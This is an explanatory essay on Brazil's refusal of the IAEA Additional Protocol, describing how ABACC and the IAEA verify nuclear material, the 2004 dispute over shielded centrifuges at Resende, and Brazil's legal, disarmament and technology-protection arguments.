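# Brazil's refusal of the IAEA Additional Protocol and the limits of ABACC

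## How Brazil and Argentina verify each other, and what the Additional Protocol would add

Brazil and Argentina founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991 as a joint inspectorate to check that neither country is turning nuclear material into weapons. It works alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that does the same job worldwide. The accounting, inspections and monitoring that both bodies carry out are usually called safeguards. In its *General Statement of the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials* (2025), ABACC describes itself as the only binational organisation that applies safeguards to all of its members' nuclear activity.

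Three disputes over what inspectors may see in Brazil have strained this arrangement. In 2004 Brazil kept IAEA inspectors from seeing the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant. It also refuses the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that would give the IAEA more information and wider access. Finally, Brazil plans to build a nuclear-powered submarine, and the rules for verifying its fuel are still unfinished.

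### Two rivals open their plants

Argentina and Brazil had each sought an independent nuclear programme since the 1940s. Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge give industrial development as one motive. Another was the balance of power around the River Plate basin, where each country doubted that the other's programme was peaceful. Brazil made its first real progress under the military regime of 1964 to 1985, and its navy developed the technology to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235. Whether this amounted to a bomb project is still disputed. In *An Evolving Identity*, based on two years of interviews, Kassenova (2014) found that foreign observers commonly take a Brazilian weapons programme as fact. Brazil's own political and technical elites still debate the question, and they speak of a broad competition with Argentina more than of an arms race.

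Neither country had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, whose non-nuclear members must place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA inspected some plants in both countries, mostly where a foreign supplier had insisted on it, but it had no access to the enrichment plants each country had built for itself.

Relations between Brazil and Argentina improved slowly. Their military governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in May 1980. Argentina told Brazil in November 1983 that it had enriched uranium, and Brazil told Argentina of its own success in September 1987. A joint working group on nuclear policy met seven times between late 1985 and the end of 1988, when both countries had civilian governments. They took the decisive step in November 1990 at Foz do Iguaçu, where, according to the timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade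 magazine, they created a common system for accounting and control of nuclear material, began reciprocal inspections and opened talks with the IAEA.

The bilateral agreement of 18 July 1991 confined both countries to peaceful uses of nuclear energy and set up ABACC to run the common system. On 13 December 1991 Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which brought in the IAEA and took effect in March 1994. Brazil joined the NPT only in 1998. It kept the Quadripartite Agreement rather than negotiate a new safeguards agreement, and the IAEA's *Country Factsheets* (2026) list a 1999 exchange of letters that ties the Quadripartite Agreement to the NPT.

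### From the plant's books to Vienna

Under the *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991), both states accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their nuclear activities, which makes it a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Verification starts with the operator of each plant, who keeps a running account of the uranium, plutonium and thorium in every "material balance area", a zone small enough to measure everything that enters and leaves. The operators' records go into national reports to ABACC, which checks the reports, keeps central accounts for both countries and sends the IAEA a monthly statement of every change in inventory.

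At intervals the operator stops and takes stock, and inspectors verify the result. The test is a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and losses) − closing stock as measured

Suppose a plant opens the year with 10 tonnes of uranium, receives 5 and ships 4. Its books should show 11 tonnes. If the measured stock is 10.99 tonnes, 10 kilograms are unaccounted for. Measurement error could easily explain that gap if the material is natural uranium. The same 10 kilograms of highly enriched uranium would be serious, because the IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in that form as a "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb might take.

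A balance of this kind is only as accurate as the measurements behind it, so inspectors take measurements at the plants. ABACC's distinctive rule is that inspectors from each country inspect the other country's plants. They weigh containers, take samples for laboratories, audit the books, and fix seals and cameras so that nobody can move material unnoticed between visits. They also carry out design information verification, comparing a plant as built with the design its government has declared.

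Each government nominates inspectors from its country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions rather than employing them full-time. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) presents this as a strength, because people who work with such plants know what to look for. It also raises the concern that the industry is inspecting itself. The cross-border rule does much to address this, since an Argentine engineer has little reason to protect a Brazilian plant. It does less to address the suspicion that both industries might share an interest in keeping outsiders at a distance, and for that the system relies on the IAEA.

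The Quadripartite Agreement requires the IAEA to make independent measurements rather than simply adopt ABACC's findings, and a protocol to the agreement requires each agency to reach its own conclusions. The two must also avoid duplicating work, so in practice they inspect together, draw their samples from the same randomly chosen items and share equipment. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries at the end of 2024. ABACC gives the IAEA its inspection reports, and the IAEA informs ABACC of its own results. A Liaison Committee of the four parties, which must meet at least once a year, handles issues the technical staff cannot settle. The committee held its 24th meeting in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026, according to ABACC's website.

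During routine inspections, IAEA inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and to the records. The agency must give a day's notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% and a week's notice elsewhere, though it may make some routine inspections without notice. A state may ask for a special accounting zone around a commercially sensitive process, and may insist that the IAEA examine sensitive design documents on the state's premises or ABACC's. Brazil could therefore cite treaty language when it hid its centrifuges.

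### The size of the operation

ABACC is small, with a permanent Secretariat of six Argentinians and six Brazilians, plus eleven support staff. Its two senior officers, one from each country, alternate yearly as Secretary and Deputy Secretary. At the end of 2024 it had 100 listed inspectors, 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine, and it called on 55 of them that year. The workload, from the latest annual report, was as follows.

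| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| of which enrichment facilities | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| of which unannounced | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Design verification visits | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

(The report's summary gives 76 facilities.) Brazil has half as many facilities as Argentina but took about 70% of the inspection effort, partly because inspectors had to be at the Angra 2 power station almost continuously from April to September while its operator moved spent fuel into dry storage. For 2025, ABACC reports 75 facilities, 119 inspections and 98 inspectors.

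ABACC's Secretary, Marco Marzo, wrote that Brazil and Argentina had complied with all the terms of their bilateral agreement in 2024. The summary of ABACC's report for that year says, more carefully, that the Secretariat found no evidence of non-compliance, which is the claim that inspections can support.

### Decisions that need both governments

A Commission with two members from each country governs ABACC. The Commission sets guidelines for the Secretariat, supervises it and appoints the inspectors. Because neither country has a majority, neither government can direct ABACC alone.

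Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA can each veto any amendment to the Quadripartite Agreement. Both governments and ABACC must also accept any addition to the list of materials that count as nuclear. The agreement lasts only as long as the two states remain parties to their bilateral agreement, so the IAEA's legal basis in both countries depends on a treaty to which it is not a party.

Other decisions need the agreement of only one of the two governments. ABACC, the IAEA and the state where a plant is located agree on the detailed rules for that plant, known as Subsidiary Arrangements. Under Article 13, the IAEA and the state that owns a submarine make the arrangement for its fuel, and the other state has no vote.

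### What the IAEA can conclude about Brazil today

Each year the IAEA publishes a conclusion about nuclear material in each country, and its wording depends on the agreements in force. For a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, the IAEA concludes at most that *declared* nuclear material, meaning material the state has reported to inspectors, remained in peaceful activities. If a state has both agreements and the IAEA has finished a wider evaluation, it can conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It drew this broader conclusion for 75 states for 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*. For the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT, the conclusion covers only material in selected facilities, as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across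 190 states in 2024*.

Brazil is among the states whose declared nuclear material the IAEA can vouch for. The IAEA's 2026 list of safeguards agreements with Brazil includes no Additional Protocol.

The Quadripartite Agreement gives the IAEA "the right and the obligation" to ensure safeguards on all nuclear material in Brazil, declared or not. If the information it receives is inadequate, Article 71 allows a special inspection, which can extend to places that routine inspectors never visit. The IAEA must first consult the state and ABACC, and it needs their agreement to enter. If they refuse, it can take the disagreement to its Board of Governors or to arbitration. If the matter is urgent, the Board can call on the state to act at once, without waiting for arbitration. If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, it can report the state to the UN Security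 Council.

These powers are strong on paper but hard to invoke, because a special inspection is in effect a public accusation and the IAEA needs some ground for suspicion before it can demand one. In 1993 it demanded special inspections of two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The IAEA has hardly used the power since.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

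The Additional Protocol was a response to the failure of safeguards in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme while a comprehensive safeguards agreement was in force. Iraq's declared material had been in order, but it had done some of the secret work at a site the IAEA regularly visited. The IAEA's Board approved a model text in May 1997, and each state that accepts it concludes its own protocol based on that model.

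The Additional Protocol would first give the IAEA more information. An ordinary safeguards declaration covers nuclear material, and the protocol extends it to the industry around that material. A state reports its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research even where no nuclear material is present, the use and contents of every building on a nuclear site, its exports of specialised equipment and its plans for the next ten years. It also reports the workshops that make centrifuge components. In Brazil this would apply to the navy, which supplies the enrichment technology to the civilian plant. The wider declaration gives the IAEA more facts to check against trade records, satellite images and one another, which could help it find the centrifuge manufacturing that a secret enrichment plant would need.

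The protocol also lets inspectors visit any place on a nuclear site, and other declared locations such as mines, normally with 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a site for other work, they need to give only two hours' notice to visit other places on it. They can also ask to take environmental samples at other locations, usually swipes of dust in which a laboratory can find single particles of enriched uranium or plutonium. A state that cannot grant such a visit must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

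Brazil is already subject to short-notice inspections and swipe sampling. In 2024, ABACC made 15 unannounced inspections there and collected 56 environmental samples across Brazil and Argentina. Inspectors currently use these methods in and around places that hold declared nuclear material. The Additional Protocol would also let them use these methods in a building where the state says there is no such material, without having to make an allegation first.

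The protocol does not give inspectors unlimited access. Under a provision called managed access, a state can shroud equipment or restrict a route to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons, as long as the IAEA can still do what it came for. The IAEA also needs separate approval from its Board to take samples over a wide area rather than at a particular location. Signing the protocol does not automatically bring the broader conclusion. The IAEA first has to evaluate the country as a whole, which can take years, and even then its finding rests on having seen no sign of undeclared material, which is well short of proof that none exists. The finding still covers the whole country, which even careful accounting at declared plants cannot do.

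### ABACC as a model for others

ABACC is itself the most persistent advocate of copying its model. In its 2025 statement to a preparatory meeting for the NPT's review conference, it reported more than 3,600 inspections since its founding, over 350 of them unannounced, and offered the Argentine-Brazilian framework as an inspiration for other non-proliferation and disarmament efforts. It argued that the spread of small reactors and of dry storage for spent fuel will strain the IAEA's resources, and that regional inspectorates can take on some of the work. It conceded that the international community has not actively promoted such systems elsewhere. In August 2026, at a conference of nuclear-material specialists in Texas, an ABACC officer again presented the agency as a potential reference for other regions (ABACC, 2026).

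This is mainly an argument about cost, addressed to regions that expect more nuclear power. It does not show that two governments that distrust each other could start with mutual inspections. ABACC says its creation reflected trust that had already developed, and the treaty that established it came eleven years after the two countries' first nuclear accord.

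## The 2004 dispute over the Resende centrifuges

Brazil makes fuel for its two nuclear power reactors, Angra 1 and Angra 2, at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. In 2000 the state company that runs the site, Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB), hired the navy to build an enrichment plant there using centrifuges the navy had designed. A centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder filled with uranium hexafluoride gas. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers pipe hundreds of them together into a "cascade". According to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, the plant was to have four modules by 2015, with four cascades in the first.

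### The refusals of early 2004

The dispute began a year before newspapers reported it. According to ABACC (2003), the IAEA proposed a way of safeguarding the first module in January 2003, then in April added conditions that went beyond that module. In *Brazil is open to inspection of nuclear facilities* (Gutierres and Malavolta, 2004), Brazil's science minister, Eduardo Campos, says that talks between Brazil and the IAEA broke off in June. ABACC continued working with Brazil alone, and by September the two had agreed on an approach for the first two cascades. It relied on "perimeter control", which meant monitoring what crossed the boundary around the centrifuges rather than the centrifuges themselves.

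IAEA inspectors who visited Resende in February and March 2004 found the centrifuges behind panels. Morrison, in *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*, writes that the panels hid both the rotors and their casings. Brazil's refusal to show the centrifuges became public on 4 April, when the Washington Post broke the story, as UPI's *Brazil keeping nuclear inspectors at bay* (2004) reported the same day. Some accounts, including Arms Control Today's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*, mistakenly date the refusal itself to April.

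Brazil's foreign ministry answered on 5 April in a note that Agência Brasil (2004) published in full. The ministry denied setting any condition that would rule out effective safeguards. It said the plant would enrich uranium only to 5%, that Brazil was entitled to protect its technological secrets, and that ABACC had already accepted Brazil's proposed procedures. Brazilian officials offered to let inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and the area around it, according to Arms Control Today's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*.

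Both sides could cite the Quadripartite Agreement, which obliges the IAEA to verify all nuclear material (Article 2) but also to take account of the need to preserve technological secrets (Article 4). According to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil also reportedly feared that unannounced inspections would leave it only two hours to cover the sensitive parts, which helps to explain why it preferred panels that stayed in place.

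### What a uranium balance can show

Inspectors at an enrichment plant need to know that no declared uranium is missing, that nobody is enriching uranium beyond the declared level, and that no undeclared uranium is passing through the machines. Brazil based its case on what inspectors can learn by weighing the gas cylinders and measuring the enrichment of their contents.

Suppose the plant takes in 10,000 kg of natural uranium and turns it into fuel-grade uranium at 4%, leaving depleted uranium, or "tails", at 0.3%. The uranium-235 that enters must equal the uranium-235 that leaves, so if P is the weight of the product:

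10,000 × 0.711% = P × 4% + (10,000 − P) × 0.3%

This gives P = 1,111 kg, and the account looks like this:

| | Uranium (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium in | 10,000 | 0.711% | 71.1 |
| Enriched product out | 1,111 | 4% | 44.4 |
| Tails out | 8,889 | 0.3% | 26.7 |

If the operator secretly removes 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, the total weight falls by only 0.3%, which might pass for measurement error. But that uranium contains about 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly enough for a first bomb. Even without seeing the centrifuges, inspectors who measure enrichment as well as weight will find 46 kg of uranium-235 instead of the expected 71 kg, a loss of more than a third. Brazil's argument was therefore sound for the diversion of declared material, but it weakens as a plant grows, because a small percentage error in a large flow can hide a significant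 amount of uranium.

The balance has a worse gap, which is that it covers only declared uranium. If a second, hidden pipe brought in another 10,000 kg of natural uranium and carried away another 1,111 kg of product, along with its tails, the declared account would still correctly show 71.1 kg of uranium-235 in and 71.1 kg out. The machines would be doing twice the work that the inspectors credited them with, so the plant would look half as efficient as it was. Palmer and Milhollin (2004) stressed this point in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, an article in the journal *Science*, and added that no rule obliges Brazil to enrich any particular amount, so a low output would not in itself raise an alarm.

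This is why the IAEA wanted to see the plant's pipework and layout. A hidden supply needs a pipe and a valve, and an operator can reach higher enrichment by connecting the cascades differently.

The safeguards gap at Resende was real in principle, but Brazil was poorly placed to exploit it in 2004. A hidden supply would have required undeclared uranium hexafluoride, and Brazil was then sending its uranium abroad to be converted into that gas while it built a pilot conversion plant. A secret feed of any size would therefore have needed a secret conversion plant or secret imports, the kind of activity that the Additional Protocol is meant to help uncover.

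### Lowering the panels

Talks resumed in Vienna in September 2004 with a new Brazilian proposal. According to an unnamed Brazilian official in NotiSur's *Brazil Stands Firm on Inspections, IAEA Backs Down* (2004), Brazil would slightly lower the panels, which stood about two metres high, to expose the tubes running to and from the centrifuges, but the machines would stay covered.

Three IAEA inspectors, from the United States, France and South Africa, went to Resende on 19 October to find out whether they could work under these limits. They could look at tubes, valves and connections but not at the centrifuge casings, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). Odair Dias Gonçalves, the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, said that the IAEA had stopped insisting on unlimited access. Melissa Fleming, speaking for the IAEA, said it would not compromise on its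 "fundamental technical requirements". The two statements are compatible if the IAEA's requirement was to know the layout.

The IAEA returned from 16 to 18 November. ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* (2004) records that both agencies then tested and approved a method for verifying the design of the first cascade from photographs, "without visual access to the centrifuges". Campos announced on 24 November that the plant would start up by the end of the year. The IAEA was still completing its assessment at that point, Fleming told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. The next day the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, confirmed "an agreement in principle", as quoted in Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*.

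The terms are confidential, but two accounts reveal a good deal. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first module but had to redesign the casings for later ones, and that inspectors would get extra surveillance where gas enters and leaves the cascades. ABACC's Secretary, dos Santos (2005), said in *Statement of ABACC at the 49th General Conference* that the approach had begun as perimeter control and moved to the principles of the Hexapartite Project, with added surveillance at selected points and a special method for verifying the design. The Hexapartite Project was an earlier agreement among Euratom, the IAEA and countries with an interest in centrifuge enrichment. Under its rules, inspectors do their accounting outside the cascades and make unannounced visits inside to check that nobody is enriching beyond the declared level.

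The final terms suggest a more even compromise than NotiSur's October headline, which described the IAEA as backing down. The IAEA dropped its demand to see the whole centrifuge, and Brazil accepted that inspectors could not do their work from the perimeter.

The plant opened much later than Campos had promised. Brazil put the first gas into it for testing in February 2005, and that September his successor, Sergio Rezende, blamed delays for a further postponement, according to Agência Brasil's *Uranium enrichment factory to open in 2006* (2005). Safeguards were no longer the obstacle by then. Both agencies were already applying the new approach, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2005* (2005). Morrison dates the inauguration to 6 May 2006, but reports from the time, including Planonow's *Brazil develops own uranium enrichment technology* (2006), agree on Friday 5 May. Four days later an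 IAEA spokesman said that the agreed measures met the agency's requirements, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN to monitor Brazil uranium-enrichment plant* (2006).

### What the panels were hiding

Brazil gave a commercial reason for keeping its centrifuge design secret. The centrifuges reportedly use two magnetic bearings where other designs use one, so that the rotor floats and loses less energy to friction. Officials claimed an efficiency gain of 25% or 30%, but both the figure and the basis for comparison varied between reports. In NotiSur's report, the comparison was with American enrichment plants, which then used gaseous diffusion, an older process that consumes far more electricity than any modern centrifuge. A 30% improvement on diffusion would not show that Brazil had a design worth keeping secret. Some critics said that Urenco, the European enrichment consortium, had tried a similar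 bearing and dropped it as inefficient. Nobody outside Brazil could check the claimed gain because the design was secret.

Palmer and Milhollin thought the commercial explanation unlikely because the IAEA has long experience of keeping industrial secrets. They suspected that Brazil was hiding where the design came from. Their main evidence concerned Karl-Heinz Schaab, who had worked for a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco. Brazil arrested him in December 1996, when Germany wanted to try him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq. Palmer and Milhollin cited a trade-press report that he and other experts had helped Brazil too. If they had, an inspector who knew Urenco's machines might recognise the design at Resende.

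Some evidence supported this. The Brazilian navy had admitted that Schaab worked on secret projects for it, according to NotiSur. Morrison adds that David Albright, a physicist and former nuclear inspector, said Germans had helped Brazil with an earlier centrifuge. A separate rumour, that Brazil had bought technology from the network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan, had much weaker support. It came from Henry Sokolski, a former US defence official, who was relaying what he described as speculation inside the IAEA.

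Campos replied that the technology was "100 percent Brazilian", and a Brazilian scientist called the Khan story absurd. The nuclear energy commission described the Science article as provocative, and INB dismissed it as speculative. None of these replies addressed what Schaab had done for the navy. The critics produced no drawing or component that tied the Resende machines to Urenco. The two explanations are compatible, since Brazilian engineers could have put their own bearing into a machine derived from a German design. The design's origin and efficiency remain unproven, and an inspector could not tell from either whether uranium was being diverted.

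The most quoted part of the Science article was its estimate that Resende could make enough uranium-235 for five or six warheads a year at first, and for 53 to 63 by 2014. Palmer and Milhollin assumed that a warhead needs 16 kg of uranium enriched to 93.5%, which takes about 3,500 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, to produce from natural uranium. They also assumed that the first cascade would supply 20,000 units a year, enough for 5.7 warheads.

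The assumed capacities look too high. World Nuclear News' *Brazil increases uranium enrichment capacity* gives 5,000 to 6,000 units a year for each cascade, so the first cascade alone could have supplied one or two warheads. The 2014 figure is based on 200,000 units, but the finished plant is to have 115,000, enough for about 33 warheads.

A better argument in the article applies to a plant of any size. Enriching uranium to 3.5% takes more than half the work needed to bring it to weapons grade, so a country with a stock of reactor fuel and a plant it can reconfigure is a good part of the way to a bomb. But this is true of any enrichment plant, with or without panels. It also concerns what Brazil could do if it openly broke its commitments, and Palmer and Milhollin themselves found little evidence that it intended to.

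### What ABACC saw and what it contributed

ABACC took part in the October and November visits, but neither its inspectors nor the IAEA's could see the centrifuges, so both agencies used the photographic method. ABACC's Argentine inspectors had accepted much the same limits elsewhere. The IAEA had also let the navy shield a group of centrifuges for several years at its pilot plant at Aramar, in the state of São Paulo, as Palmer and Milhollin concede.

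Although panels shielded the centrifuges at Aramar, ABACC and the IAEA made four unannounced inspections there together in 2004, and the IAEA made a fifth alone. The two agencies also introduced a new system for measuring neutrons among the cascades. Brazil could fairly ask why panels that were acceptable at Aramar were not acceptable at Resende. A pilot plant like Aramar handles so little uranium that only a small amount could go astray unnoticed, while a commercial plant like Resende handles enough for that amount to be substantial.

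ABACC's part in the settlement is harder to judge. It supplied much of the technical work, but the pressure for closer inspection came from the IAEA. Before the Vienna meeting, ABACC worked with Brazil on a procedure for unannounced inspections. It also bought surveillance equipment for the plant and helped test the photographic method. In February 2004 it had a group of specialists review its approach, and in April its Commission adopted the extra measures they recommended. But ABACC's early agreement with Brazil may have prolonged the dispute, because it allowed the foreign ministry to present the IAEA as the only objector. ABACC's report for 2004 says that the negotiations had been based on its approach from the beginning, although the statement by dos Santos a year later shows how much that approach had to change.

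### The fear of a precedent for Iran

The dispute came just after Iran's secret enrichment programme was exposed, when Iran was planning to install thousands of centrifuges at Natanz. Palmer and Milhollin argued that if Brazil could keep its centrifuges covered, Iran could demand the same, because the NPT offers no legal ground for treating the two countries differently. Brent Scowcroft, a former US national security adviser, had already urged Washington to make Brazil and Iran the same offer. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington think tank, accused President Bush of failing to apply his own non-proliferation policy to Brazil. It pointed out that the IAEA was already inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities.

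The US government did not accept the comparison. Secretary of State Colin Powell said in October 2004 that he did not expect the arrangement to give Iran or North Korea any bargaining power. In 2006 a White House spokesman said the difference between Brazil and Iran was trust. Brazil objected even more strongly, because it had announced its enrichment plans and nobody had found it in breach of the NPT.

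Palmer and Milhollin had the stronger legal argument. Trust gives a government reason to worry less, but safeguards agreements have no category for trusted countries, and an inspectorate that relaxed its technical requirements for friendly countries would soon have trouble enforcing them on others. In October, however, Palmer and Milhollin could not know how narrow the concession would be. A country citing Resende as a precedent would have to show its pipes and valves, accept surveillance where gas enters and leaves the cascades, and agree to another way of verifying the design, so the precedent would do little to help it hide a secret programme.

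The confrontation with Iran was over its failure for years to report nuclear material and activities, not over panels. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on those grounds in September 2005. Nobody had accused Brazil of such failures over Resende. The precedent helped Brazil itself more, by showing that a state could refuse an IAEA demand, wait, and then agree to less than the IAEA had first asked for.

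## Why Brazil still refuses the Additional Protocol

Brazil was still outside the NPT when the IAEA's Board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997. It joined in 1998. According to Brazil's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), its Congress approved the treaty on the understanding that the nuclear-armed states would halt the arms race soon and eliminate their weapons. Brazil later gave their failure to do so as its main public reason for refusing the protocol.

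Pressure to sign grew from 2004, when President George W. Bush proposed requiring every country that imported equipment for a civilian nuclear programme to accept the protocol. Brazil made its refusal formal on 18 December 2008, when the government said in its National Defence Strategy, issued by decree, that it would take on safeguards commitments beyond those in the NPT only after the nuclear-weapon states had made progress in disarming. Some 101 states had a protocol by 2010. Hibbs (2010), in *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol*, counted just six countries with significant nuclear activities without one: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela.

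Brazil's policy and technical elites were still debating whether to sign when Kassenova interviewed them in 2012 and 2013. The government's position has not changed. At the NPT's review conference on 5 May 2026, Brazil (2026) again argued that the protocol is voluntary, that inspections by two agencies already give credible assurance, and that non-proliferation cannot be separated from disarmament. It has objected on other occasions that wider access would expose its technology.

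### The right to refuse

Article III of the NPT requires Brazil to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which it has. In its 2026 statement, Brazil called additional protocols "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and said nobody may make them a condition for exercising rights under the treaty. It cited the final document of the 2010 review conference, in which the NPT's members confirmed that each state decides for itself whether to conclude a protocol.

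The best reply comes from John Carlson, an Australian safeguards expert. He argues that Article III is meant to verify that all of a state's nuclear material stays out of weapons. The IAEA's Board has determined that the agency needs the protocol's procedures to do this, so a state that withholds them does not meet the treaty's terms. Goldschmidt (2011) quotes this argument in *NSG Should Lead By Example on Sensitive Technology Transfers* and adds that the UN Security Council called on all states to bring a protocol into force in resolution 1887 (2009).

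Brazil has the stronger legal argument. The Security Council only urged states to sign, and the Board left the protocol voluntary even though it thought the procedures essential. Carlson gives a good reason for Brazil to sign but does not show that it is legally required to. Still, Brazil's right to refuse does not by itself justify refusing. Exporters are also free to choose their customers, and Brazil's objection to conditions matters mainly when exporters choose states that have signed.

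### Whether ABACC can look for hidden activities

Brazil's second argument depends on whether ABACC, the joint inspectorate, can find undeclared material. The protocol would add little if it could. But if ABACC only checks the same declared material as the IAEA, the main gap in detecting undeclared material remains. To search for hidden activities, ABACC would need a mandate, information and access.

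ABACC's mandate is to verify the peaceful use of "all nuclear materials in all nuclear activities", according to Marzo's *Statement of the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials*. A secret enrichment plant would violate the agreement that ABACC verifies.

ABACC has much less of the information it would need to detect undeclared nuclear activities. Its accounts start with declared material, and it receives no equivalent of the broader declaration that the Additional Protocol requires.

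*The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, by Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, points out that inspectors can reach an undeclared location only through a special inspection. ABACC's unannounced visits do not change that.

ABACC adds to the IAEA's checks on declared material because its inspectors in Brazil come from Argentina, which has its own interest in whether Brazil's declarations are accurate. It helps only indirectly with undeclared material. Argentine engineers who regularly work in Brazilian plants might hear of an unexplained purchase or notice that a group of specialists has moved elsewhere. This familiarity can reassure Argentina, but the IAEA cannot base a finding on it.

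Brazil's 2026 statement relies on the IAEA's repeated conclusion that Brazil has not diverted *declared* nuclear material. Nobody disputes this, but it doesn't settle whether Brazil has undeclared material or activities, which the protocol was written to help the IAEA detect. Goldschmidt argues that a regional arrangement could replace the protocol only if it gave the IAEA the same access and tools. Germany and the Netherlands have enrichment plants and a regional inspectorate, Euratom, that is older and larger than ABACC, yet they have also accepted the protocol.

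Brazil and Argentina could close part of the gap themselves, but they have not done so. According to Hibbs, ABACC's founding arrangements do not prevent it from adopting measures from the protocol if both governments expressly agree. An Argentine inspector could then visit a Brazilian centrifuge workshop, and Brazil could keep its preference for regional verification without signing a new agreement with the IAEA. Brazil would not receive the IAEA's broader conclusion unless the IAEA shared in the access, but the claim of credible assurance would be much stronger.

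Some Brazilians make the simpler argument that the protocol is unnecessary because the constitution limits nuclear activity to peaceful purposes and Brazil belongs to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. Both are serious commitments, but inspectors exist to check whether a country keeps its commitments, and a constitution can be amended. In August 2026 Renan Santos, a presidential candidate, said in a television interview that Brazil needed an atomic bomb. Carlos Alexandre de Souza (2026), in *Renan Santos ignora a Constituição com plano nuclear*, replied that Brazil would first have to change its constitution.

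In 2025 the energy minister, Alexandre Silveira, had already made remarks about nuclear weapons that his ministry then had to clarify, though they did not change official policy. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva defended enrichment for peaceful purposes when he visited the navy's Aramar centre on 19 August 2026, according to Executive Digest's *Lula da Silva defende enriquecimento de urânio no Brasil para fins pacíficos* (2026). Lula has since chosen Rui Costa to run the energy ministry in the next government, as Jornal de Brasília's *'Não fui comunicado pelo presidente', diz Silveira sobre saída do Ministério* (2026) reported. Santos's proposal and Silveira's remarks show why other countries might want more than a constitutional promise, though neither is evidence of a weapons programme.

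### Disarmament first

Kassenova identifies the lack of disarmament as the main reason Brazil refuses the protocol. Brazil regards the NPT as a bargain in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and five promised to work towards eliminating theirs. It has kept its side, so it sees no reason to accept closer inspection while the five keep their arsenals. In its 2015 report, Brazil said nobody should use proliferation concerns as a pretext for new restrictions on states that have already renounced nuclear weapons. In its 2026 statement, it pointed to wider nuclear-sharing arrangements and a renewed reliance on deterrence.

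The complaint is fair, but refusing the protocol is an odd way to press it. Countries without nuclear weapons have at least as much reason as nuclear-armed states to want warning of a secret programme in a neighbouring country. Brazil's refusal does very little harm to the United States or Russia, but it leaves Brazil's neighbours with a weaker assurance from the IAEA about Brazil than Brazil can have about most of them. According to Goldschmidt, 14 Latin American and Caribbean states had a protocol in force by 2011, including Cuba, which almost certainly did not sign to please the United States. However, none of the 14 had an enrichment industry, so their obligations under the protocol were much lighter than Brazil's would be.

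South Africa is a closer comparison. Like Brazil, it opposed making the protocol a condition for nuclear exports, but it had signed one itself. A country can therefore resist the nuclear-armed states' trade rules and still accept the protocol's inspections.

Brazil has also never said how much disarmament would be enough. In 2010 Brazilian officials warned that Brazil would be less likely to accept the protocol if the United States failed to ratify New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The United States ratified the treaty, which took effect in February 2011. Brazil still did not sign the protocol, though its officials had never promised that it would. Because a treaty that Brazil had singled out made no visible difference, the nuclear-armed states have little reason to think that another step of that size would. New START expired in February 2026, so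 Brazil's disarmament condition is now further from being met.

### Protecting technology

In June 2010 Samuel Pinheiro Guimarães, then Brazil's minister of strategic affairs, attacked the protocol as a tool of industrial espionage by advanced nuclear states. In its 2015 report, Brazil made the point more mildly, asserting a right to protect proprietary and commercial information about technology it had developed itself.

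Brazil's most concrete objection is that the protocol could expose its centrifuge technology. At Resende, Brazil had to protect machines inside one declared plant. The protocol would also cover the places where the navy makes centrifuge components, and seeing how a rotor is made may reveal more than seeing one in its casing. The protocol addresses this concern by providing for managed access. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan also have centrifuge technology to protect, and all three have accepted the protocol on those terms. Brazil's experience at Resende also suggests that it could negotiate workable limits.

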